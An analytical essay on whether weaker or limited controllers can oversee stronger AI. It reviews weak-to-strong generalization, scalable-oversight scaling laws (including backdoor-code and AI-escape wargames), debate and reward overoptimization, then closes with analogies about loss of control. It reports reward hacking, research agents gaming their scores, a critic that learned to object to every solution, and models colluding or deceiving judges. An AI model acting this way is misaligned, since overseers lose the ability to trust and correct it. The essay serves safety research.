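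The designs differ in how easily their owners could loosen them. A quantilizer's owner could do it by changing a single number. Choosing from the top 1% of actions instead of the top 10% would get better results almost every time, but it would also raise the guaranteed limit on expected harm from 10 to 100 times the ordinary level. The owner would see the better results immediately but might not notice the added risk for years.

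Voluntary limits depend on the people who adopt them. In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, promised that the company wouldn't keep developing a system that might "run away from us". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) also quotes him as saying that this was a fairly new position in the industry. If so, Microsoft may have to keep its promise while its competitors make none.

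Laws could remove some of the competitive pressure on these limits. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits on computing power because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which could have the limits built in. This seems the most practical proposal for protecting a limit from competition. But programmers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. If programmers' methods became twice as efficient every year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of 32 times as much computation after five years.

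Goertzel doubted that governments could act quickly enough, and thought that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. He would have the Nanny enforce the limits on everyone else. This would deal with competition effectively, but only after somebody had built the Nanny, installed it worldwide and persuaded or forced every major power to accept it.

A limit also has to hold as the controller upgrades itself. Goertzel's rule forbids rapid changes to the Nanny's intelligence but allows slow ones. If its capability grew by 3% a year on some suitable scale, it would be about 370 times as great after 200 years (1.03²⁰⁰), though no single year's change would look like a breach of the rule. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a Nanny that started comfortably ahead of everyone else might then lose its lead.

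### Restraining more capable systems

Some controllers need so much ability to do their job that it is doubtful whether they still count as limited. The Nanny is the clearest case. Asked how it would recognise a technology more intelligent than itself, Goertzel answered that it would supervise human projects the way an intelligent person might supervise a room full of chimpanzees. This is an argument for a controller much more capable than the people it watches, and it would no longer apply once one of their projects had produced something more intelligent than the Nanny.

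Goertzel also gave the Nanny the goal of remaining smarter and more powerful than any person for 200 years, partly to answer Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek power. Goertzel thought this argument applied mainly to systems with rivals, so his solution was to make sure the Nanny had none. But a system programmed to stay supreme is no easier to correct than one that worked out for itself that supremacy would be useful.

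A controller can sometimes be weaker than the system it checks, as in Sha's sorting example. This can work for a guardrail when harm is easy to recognise, as when an agent tries to open a file it has no permission to read. But if an agent proposes a new chemical process whose danger lies in a reaction no chemist has studied, the guardrail needs at least as much knowledge of chemistry as the agent.

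Bengio and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their proposal does not limit the Scientist AI's understanding. It could in principle be more intelligent than the agents it checks. The proposals that seem best able to restrain a powerful system therefore limit the controller's goals and freedom to act rather than its intelligence. They give little support to the idea that a less intelligent controller would be more reliable.

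A system with very little intelligence could still have power over a more intelligent one. For example, it could control the only switch for a data centre's electricity, and the more intelligent system inside would have no physical way to override it. But the simple system would need judgement to know when to use the switch. If people decide instead, the more intelligent system can try to persuade them.

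### Keeping a goal for millions of years

None of these designs guarantees that the controller will still have the same goal in the distant future. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that such stability would be possible for advanced AI. Human institutions drift because their members die, and their successors have different values and read the founding documents differently. A digital system doesn't have to age, and its owners can copy it exactly, compare the copies and restore a damaged one. Finnveden and his colleagues concluded that, with enough investment, an institution built on general AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

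The copying is easy to illustrate. Suppose a billion bits of data, each a 0 or a 1, describe a controller's goal, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any century. If there are several copies in different places, a simple program can compare them once a century and correct each bit by majority vote. With three copies, a vote goes wrong only if at least two have flipped, which has a probability of about 3p², where p is one in a million. With five copies the probability is about 10p³. The expected number of wrong bits after ten million years is then roughly as follows:

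| Copies | Wrong bits after ten million years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 million |
| 3 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.001 |

Keeping two extra copies of the goal data reduces a few hundred errors to almost none. The program that compares the copies needs no intelligence, because it doesn't have to interpret the data or even identify them as a goal. Drexler suggests restoring an old version after each task, which is just as simple.

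The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If an enemy altered three of the five in the same way, the altered version would win the vote and the program would overwrite the two correct copies. Builders can make this harder by spreading the copies out and locking the comparison program into hardware. But recognising an enemy disguised as a repair crew takes much more intelligence than comparing two files.

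Applying an old goal to new circumstances also takes intelligence. For example, a controller might be built to protect the native species of a valley. After 10,000 years, the climate could have changed, some of the original plants could survive only as hybrids, and others could have moved to the next valley. Even a perfectly preserved instruction wouldn't specify whether the hybrids count as native or whether the controller should follow the plants that left. An unintelligent controller might guard an empty valley for ever, which would be stable, but not in the way its builders would have wanted.

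Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing AI minds as well as instructions. If the meaning of the goal came into question, the institution could start a fresh copy of an AI that understood the goal at the beginning, ask for its judgement, and shut it down before it had time to change. The archives themselves could be unintelligent, so that they never reinterpret what they store.

This is a good design for preventing drift, but it relies on advisers with general intelligence and the right goals. Their stability would come from being digital and being restarted regularly, which are options for a system of any intelligence. The advisers would also restart with no knowledge of the previous 10,000 years, so somebody would have to explain the hybrids to them and could influence their answer by choosing what to explain.

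## Experiments in which weaker models supervise stronger ones

Many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on a less capable system supervising a more capable one. Researchers can already test this on a small scale by having a weaker AI model train, judge or check a stronger one. Weak supervisors often get good results from stronger models, but they tend to do worse as the gap in ability widens and as the stronger model is trained more to score well with them.

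### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a model learns a task from a teacher that is worse at it than the model could be. They taught a small language model a task using correct answers, then trained a much larger model on the small one's answers to new questions, including its mistakes. The larger model could have copied those mistakes, but in almost every case it did better than its teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization.

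They measured it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score the larger model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

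The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last result is the most worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots, which makes this task the closest of the three to teaching a system what to aim for.

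Burns and colleagues propose that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its earlier training on text, so the teacher's answers only have to indicate which task to do. This fits their finding that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical account in which the weak model draws out knowledge that the strong one already has.

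Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments with the same pattern, in which adding more of the teacher's answers eventually eliminated the benefit.

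Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why supervising superhuman models may be harder than their experiments suggest. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so imitating human supervisors' mistakes may be easy for them, whereas GPT-4 had not been trained to imitate small models before the experiments. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out of a model. They also didn't test what happens when a second model is trained to score well on preferences learned this way.

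*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a later study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a much higher score on the preference task, using two small open models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, though another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance.

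The researchers also had trouble supervising their own agents, which found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these. This is one reason to treat the 0.97 figure with some caution, although the researchers checked two of the methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on.

### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They used chess-style Elo ratings. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots. It also had separate ratings for how well it played as the overseer and as the opponent trying to defeat oversight in each of four games.

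From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters' results stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
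| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, the overseen faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve, the overseen stay level | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

A gap in general ability matters only to the extent that it produces a gap in skill at the particular game. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched when their general ratings are equal. If the overseen model has a 400-point lead, the overseer has a 9% chance of winning when each extra point of general ability gives the overseen model one point of skill at the game, and a 36% chance when it gives only a quarter of a point. Forecasting whether oversight will work therefore requires knowing the task as well as how much smarter the overseen model is.

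The estimates also cover oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. If the task is easy enough to give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally intelligent opponent, and skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides, the overseer has a 50% chance of success against a model 400 points above it. Splitting that gap into two stages of 200 points each gives a 76% chance per stage and 58% overall. Four stages give 85% per stage but only 52% overall. Without the overseer's advantage, two stages succeed 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single stage.

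These numbers are rough because Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to results from models they had told to behave deceptively, and tested only single stages of oversight. In the coding game, more capable models won more often because more of the flaws they put in the code worked, not because they were better at hiding working flaws.

Engels and colleagues also considered oversight that has to succeed repeatedly. If the chance of permanently losing control is 1% each year, the chance of still having it falls to half after about 69 years. For an even chance of keeping control for a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 7 in 10 million. A controller on a mission as long as the one Watts's starship is on would need to be far more reliable than any overseer in these games.

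### Debate with weaker judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each debater will point out the other's mistakes, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and several AI judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and the judges chose between two statements before and after each debate. The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten wrong. Groups that used weighted voting reached 65.3%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, people did no better than before.

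Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one set of tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could have been due to chance. These judges had less to gain from debate than the human judges did because they already knew most of the answers.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic argued that the solution was right or wrong, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Judges in these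 pairs accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and both kinds of problem had answers that a computer could check. But the second condition makes sense, and it sets a minimum for how capable a judge must be. A judge might never notice by itself that a program fails on negative numbers, but if a critic points this out, the judge must be able to test the program with one.

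Very weak judges may do better if their advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports tests in which two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but made two stronger judges' results 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method seems well suited to a limited controller as long as the advisers are honest. If both wanted to mislead the judge in the same way, they wouldn't disagree, and the judge would miss that warning sign. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might also work together to deceive the judge.

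### Training against a fixed judge

The debaters in those experiments didn't learn from the judges' decisions. In training, by contrast, a model may adjust to a judge's scores many thousands of times. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. They let a large model's scores stand for true quality and trained smaller models to predict its preferences. The smaller models' scores then served as the proxy. The simplest way to push up a proxy score is to write n answers and keep the one that scores highest. The true quality R of the chosen answer followed the curve

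R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's ordinary ones, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's mistakes eat into the improvement. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
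| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising down the table, so someone who saw only that score would think 60,000 answers were best. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which means true quality rose higher before falling.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept a faulty score fixed and varied the ability of the system trying to maximise it. In one simulation, an AI controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but scored the AI on average speed. Small models let their cars join the traffic. Larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down.

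A small example shows why this scored well. Suppose that ten cars all travel at 50 miles per hour if the last one joins the others. If it stops instead, the other nine can travel at 60, which raises the average speed to 54 even though the last driver is permanently stuck.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty scores in four simulated settings. In five of the nine cases, more capable models did worse by the true measure, and in four of those five the change was sudden. The traffic AI's designers had written its goal themselves, and the goal was the same at every model size, but someone who had watched only the small models would have had little warning of what the large ones did.

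More capable models don't always exploit a proxy more. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model exploited the same proxy no more than a smaller one did, but they tested only two sizes and warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features of an answer, such as its length.

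Some imperfect scores don't lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no damage. The danger comes from errors that give some bad answers higher scores than good ones.

People can sometimes predict what a model will learn by studying the score used to train it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that was trained in legal reasoning with a score for surface features of its answers. The model gave longer answers with more citations and stopped committing to a conclusion, while its accuracy fell. The paper proves that if such a score doesn't penalise declining to answer, the best policy is never to commit. Anyone who had examined the score closely enough could therefore have foreseen the model's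 behaviour, even though it was the opposite of what a client would want from a lawyer.

Improving the judge helps only up to a point. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with judges that reason before giving a score. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well even with a stronger judge, but only because they had learned to write answers that mislead AI judges in general. Retraining the judge on fresh feedback slows the problem with diminishing gains, according to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that going from one round of retraining to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

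The most encouraging recent result is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

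They then added a critic, a second copy of the model rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. This recovers about 45% of the gap, by the same kind of calculation as PGR. Kenton and colleagues think it is more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, since nobody can tell when to stop training without the correct answers.

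The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle mistakes. When they weakened the judge further, the model learned more quickly to exploit it, though letting the model reply to the critic made up for much of this.

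More capable judges thus stayed reliable longer in both Gao's and Kenton's experiments. This is evidence against making a controller less capable than it needs to be when its job is to judge a stronger system.

### Bringing out knowledge and enforcing a goal

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the strong model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and nothing suggests that it had a goal that conflicted with the task. The weak teacher had to show it what to do but didn't have to overcome any resistance. The same supervision would probably be much less useful for a strong model whose goals did conflict with the task.

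These experiments therefore don't show that a weak supervisor can keep a strong model pursuing a goal it would otherwise drop. A model with a different goal could behave well only on the answers it identified as ones the supervisor could check, much as evaluation awareness lets a model behave well only in tests.

Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing a model with a conflicting goal. They told the model to give wrong answers, then trained it with the weaker judge as before. At first the model followed the instruction, though it sometimes failed to hide this. As training continued, it began solving the problems correctly instead and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers suspect that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

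This shows that rewards from a weak judge can override an instruction to do badly. But Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a "relatively mild stress test", and they did not test models that had learned to misbehave during training, leaving that for future work. An instruction may be much easier to override than a goal acquired over long training.

The same rewards also overrode an instruction. In some runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. It often did so early in training, but by the end it almost never said a solution was correct, because criticizing solutions earned more reward.

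## Analogies from biology, evolution and institutions

No experiment has yet put a weak supervisor in charge of a much stronger system that has a firm goal of its own. People on both sides of the debate argue from cases that look similar, involving babies, brains, companies and apes.

### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy concludes that because two things are alike in some ways, a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid had little reason to think that any of these similarities produces life.

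In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann relied on fewer similarities, but more relevant ones. He was testing a drug with a structure similar to morphine's, and noticed that it made mice curl their tails into an S, which had previously been seen only with morphine. He guessed that the drug would also relieve pain, and later tests confirmed it. A drug's structure is the sort of thing that causes its effects, whereas nobody had shown that having a moon causes life.

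In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that in a good analogy, the known likenesses must be causally connected to the feature in question, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks a strictly causal condition is too narrow because it rules out analogies in mathematics. Under his own theory, an analogy still needs a clear link in the first case and a reason to think the same link could hold in the second.

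For AI, the test comes down to three steps:

1. List the likenesses.
2. List the differences.
3. Ask whether the likenesses include whatever causes the result, and whether any of the differences would remove that cause.

Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of farm animals, but claimed only that the comparison made his theory probable "in some very slight degree".

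### A mother and her baby

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the remark. Hinton expects capable AI agents to seek survival and more control, so he wants developers to give them something like a maternal instinct. According to TechCentral.ie, he has kept repeating the idea, including on Canadian radio in February 2026.

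A baby resembles a limited controller in that it can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, though it is far less capable than she is and depends on her completely. It can do this because mammals that ignored their young left fewer descendants, so evolution produced mothers who find a baby's cry hard to ignore. The baby can only signal and has no power to make her respond. Helplessness alone would not protect it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs.

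An AI system has no such ancestry, so somebody would have to build the motive. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, argues that love and friendship depend on the particular history of primates. An AI has no toes, so it can't work out what a stubbed toe feels like by imagining stubbing its own. The dependence on history is a good argument against expecting maternal care to appear by accident. It is a weaker argument against training a system to care, which is closer to what Hinton wants, but his analogy doesn't explain how to do that.

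"Control" also overstates the baby's influence over its mother. A mother protects her baby but doesn't always obey it, and will have it vaccinated while it screams. Hinton seems to accept this, since he said that you can fire an assistant but can't fire your mother. With an AI in the mother's role, people would give up the power to switch it off.

TechCentral.ie's columnist calls the idea sexist. WORLD's *AI is not your mom* objects that selflessness makes no practical sense, so a mother has to keep choosing it, and a system that learns might stop. Hinton answers that most caring AIs wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is the familiar argument that an agent protects its goals, and it works only if the agent judges changes to them by its present goals.

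In a LessWrong discussion, *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, one participant preferred building general principles of cooperation and trust into AI. Another replied that master and servant is a relationship too, and thought that if people could reliably enforce it, the biggest remaining risk would be the harm they did to themselves with so much power.

Hinton is probably wrong that a baby controlling its mother is the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. A rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can make a dog bite by infecting its nervous system. The baby example also doesn't suggest that a controller benefits from being limited, since a slightly cleverer baby would be at least as good at getting its mother's attention.

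### The brain's fixed drives

The human brain is a better example for defenders of limited controllers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex and starts out a bit like an untrained neural network. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows fairly fixed rules that evolution supplied.

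The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked out this picture in detail. He estimates that the steering system makes up less than a tenth of the human brain. It doesn't directly represent ideas such as debt or popularity, but it sends the reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in roughly similar ways, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its steering system rewards different things. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both systems, so the names "old brain" and "new brain", which people sometimes use for them, are misleading.

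The steering system also needs its own senses. A mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead and makes the mouse run. The circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns and genes can't specify in advance which cells will represent a hawk. Builders of an AI controller have a similar reason to give it its own sensors, so it doesn't depend on the stronger system's description of events.

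This analogy does well on the causal part of the test, because developers who train a model by rewarding some of its actions use much the same mechanism, in which a simple score shapes a complicated learner. The brain also shows how being limited can help. Hunger lasts a lifetime partly because the circuits behind it learn very little and don't respond to arguments, so a hunger striker still feels hungry even with excellent reasons not to eat.

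The same rigidity explains the failures. Heroin produces a powerful reward although nothing good has happened to the user. Contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children. People have also learned to adjust the steering system, with drugs such as semaglutide that reduce appetite. A squirrel can do none of this, and more capable learners have more ways to get a reward without doing what the reward was for, or to alter the system that produces it.

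The brain offers some support for the claim that intelligence makes motives harder to predict. Someone who understood the brain's steering system could predict that people will want food, warmth and company, but not that one of them will spend her life studying medieval coins. Squirrels develop fewer interests that are hard to predict from their drives. But the coin collector's interest also came from what she read and whom she met, so someone who knew her history could predict it much better than someone who knew only her drives.

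### Evolution and human motives

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that capable minds come to pursue things other than what they were selected for, which in our case was passing on genes. One of their examples is the taste for sugar. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, and it was easier for genes to link sweetness to pleasure than to build in a concept of healthy food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce similar proxies, because developers also select for useful behaviour without designing the motives behind it.

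In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson restates the argument as one about forecasting. Someone who knew only what natural selection favours would have found it very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, or that peacocks would like enormous tails.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small mismatches between an agent's goals and the intended target grow when the agent pursues those goals to extremes. It is replying to the objection that evolution's result is fairly close to the target because many people still want children. Parents would still love a child who somehow gave up its genes, so they care about the child rather than the genes.

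The most detailed criticism comes from Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He points out that evolution adjusted brains only indirectly, by changing the genes that set up how each brain learns. Each brain then learned from its own life. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern people as two separate training runs. It is unsurprising that a child who grows up with ice cream comes to like it, because eating it is rewarding.

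Developers worry that a system they train once will then behave differently in a new situation. In Pope's view, the history of human tastes is no evidence about that, because modern people were never trained in the old environment.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that AI training is more like a person's learning over a lifetime than like evolution. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the outcome. Evolution could influence a brain only through the genome, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every number in a network directly. In their example, a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to agree.

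Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ, but think the difference makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, which is too small to hold a full guide to when lying is safe. In our ancestors' groups, the simplest way for genes to make someone look like a good friend was therefore often to make them one. Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. Gradient descent could therefore produce a convincing imitation of friendship without the motive.

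That is a fair point, but size alone doesn't favour either result, because the extra room could equally hold a more accurate version of the motive developers intended.

Pope also criticises a related claim, that AI capability will suddenly leap ahead as human capability did, too fast for anyone to correct its goals. He attributes the human leap to culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, that learning is lost at death. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of theirs, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers already keep much more of their systems' learning, so they can't produce a similar leap by starting to preserve it. Pope allows that AI could still advance quickly in other ways, such as through AI systems doing AI research, which has since begun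 to happen. He expects today's alignment methods mostly to keep working through such advances.

Pope concludes that we shouldn't cite evolution at all in forecasting how fast AI will develop once we know the mechanism behind the human case and know that AI lacks it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. But the standard is close to Hesse's, and it seems right for any argument that relies on a mechanism. It also applies to the optimists, because the child who learns to disapprove of moneylending has human drives, including a wish for other people's approval, that may have no equivalent in a language model.

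The human case still shows that a creature can understand what it was selected for without wanting it. Biologists know what natural selection favours, but they use contraception like other people do.

A LessWrong essay, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, proposes comparing AI training to animal breeding, in which breeders choose the traits they want, rather than to natural selection. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within several generations some of the foxes were seeking out human company. The result is encouraging because Belyaev selected for friendly behaviour and got what looks like a friendly motive. But no fox was clever enough to recognise the test and fake tameness to pass it. Some AI models can already recognise tests, so the analogy becomes less reliable as models improve.

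### Owners, voters and experts

Shareholders often know much less about a company than its managers do, and voters know less about interest rates than central bankers do. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Principals keep some control through the law, rivals for the agent's job, and the power to dismiss the agent.

In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of this control into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still doesn't do exactly what would be best for the principal.

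A principal can sometimes judge results without understanding the work. Since 1997 the British government has set a target for inflation and left the Bank of England to choose interest rates. The target is now 2%, and if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%. Shoppers could tell that something had gone wrong, but few could judge how much was the Bank's fault and how much came from higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

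Dismissal and punishment deter a manager from stealing when she expects to lose more than she would gain. Suppose she could steal $1 million, and would lose $8 million in earnings and freedom if caught. If auditors would catch her one time in four, her expected loss is $2 million and the theft isn't worth it. If she is clever enough to get caught only one time in twenty, her expected loss falls to $400,000, so only her conscience protects the shareholders.

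Shareholders can be less clever than the manager they oversee, but they need someone equally clever on their side. Auditors, judges and rivals for her job are about as able as she is and don't take her orders. Shareholders also mostly lack information rather than intelligence, and could learn accounting if they had to. People supervising a superintelligence would have neither advantage unless other AI systems of similar ability worked honestly for them. AI debate and guardrails are attempts to copy these independent checks, and would fail if the systems colluded against their human supervisors.

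Punishment also deters only those who have something to lose. A manager fears prison, but shutdown would deter an AI system only if its goal required it to keep running.

Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft as an example to argue that power comes in degrees. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that developers will have only one try, because methods tested on a weak AI must still work once the AI is strong enough to win a conflict. Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but that Microsoft couldn't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them.

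There probably will be such a period. But Microsoft is safe partly for reasons that AI systems may not share. It needs many thousands of employees to cooperate with its plans, and they have families and consciences and could go to prison. If managers ordered them to seize a government building, most would refuse and some would call the police. If the workforce were made up of copies of one AI model, there might be none that would object.

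### Humans and other apes

Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks whether humans could keep control of their future after building machines much more intelligent than themselves. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich describe how humans came to dominate stronger and faster species through intelligence, and they see no reason to think human intelligence is the limit.

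The analogy with humans and gorillas is good evidence that greater intelligence can bring power over the less intelligent. But people gained that power through language, tools and knowledge built up over many generations, more than through individual intelligence. One unarmed person in a forest has no power over a gorilla. AI systems may be even better placed than people to build up shared knowledge, since they can copy what they learn to each other.

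But apes had no part in choosing what humans want, whereas AI developers design their systems, test early versions and reject those that behave badly, however imperfectly. Boudry and Friederich attach a similar condition to their warning about machines with a human-like desire for domination and resources. On their account, whether people should fear an intelligent machine depends on whether natural selection shaped it. In a summary of the paper, Boudry explains that it answers an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection among AI systems to make them selfish.

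The apes' fate also depended on human motives. Hunters and farmers destroyed most of the mountain gorillas' habitat, but the gorillas' numbers have risen since the 1980s, to just over a thousand, because people decided to protect them. The gorillas did nothing to bring this about. They depend on humans much as the baby depends on its mother, though humans are less reliable protectors.

### What each analogy establishes

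Some analogies make a position vivid without providing any evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to dragons raised in captivity, and say it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, since the adults will roast their owners either way. Barnett and colleagues point out that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they would respond to careful rearing.

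The real cases differ in how much of their cause could carry over to AI:

| Analogy | What produces the result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mother and baby | The mother's motives | A weaker party can be safe without power, but there is no method to copy |
| Brain's fixed drives | Simple rewards that train a learner | A mechanism that developers already use, along with its failures |
| Human evolution | Selection of creatures that couldn't understand the target | Intelligent minds can end up with unintended goals |
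| Selective breeding | People choosing the behaviour they want | A mechanism that works on animals too simple to fake the behaviour |
| Owners and managers | Law, rivalry and dismissal | A mechanism that works while equally able parties support the weaker one |
| Humans and apes | A cleverer species whose motives the others didn't shape | A weaker party can lose control completely |

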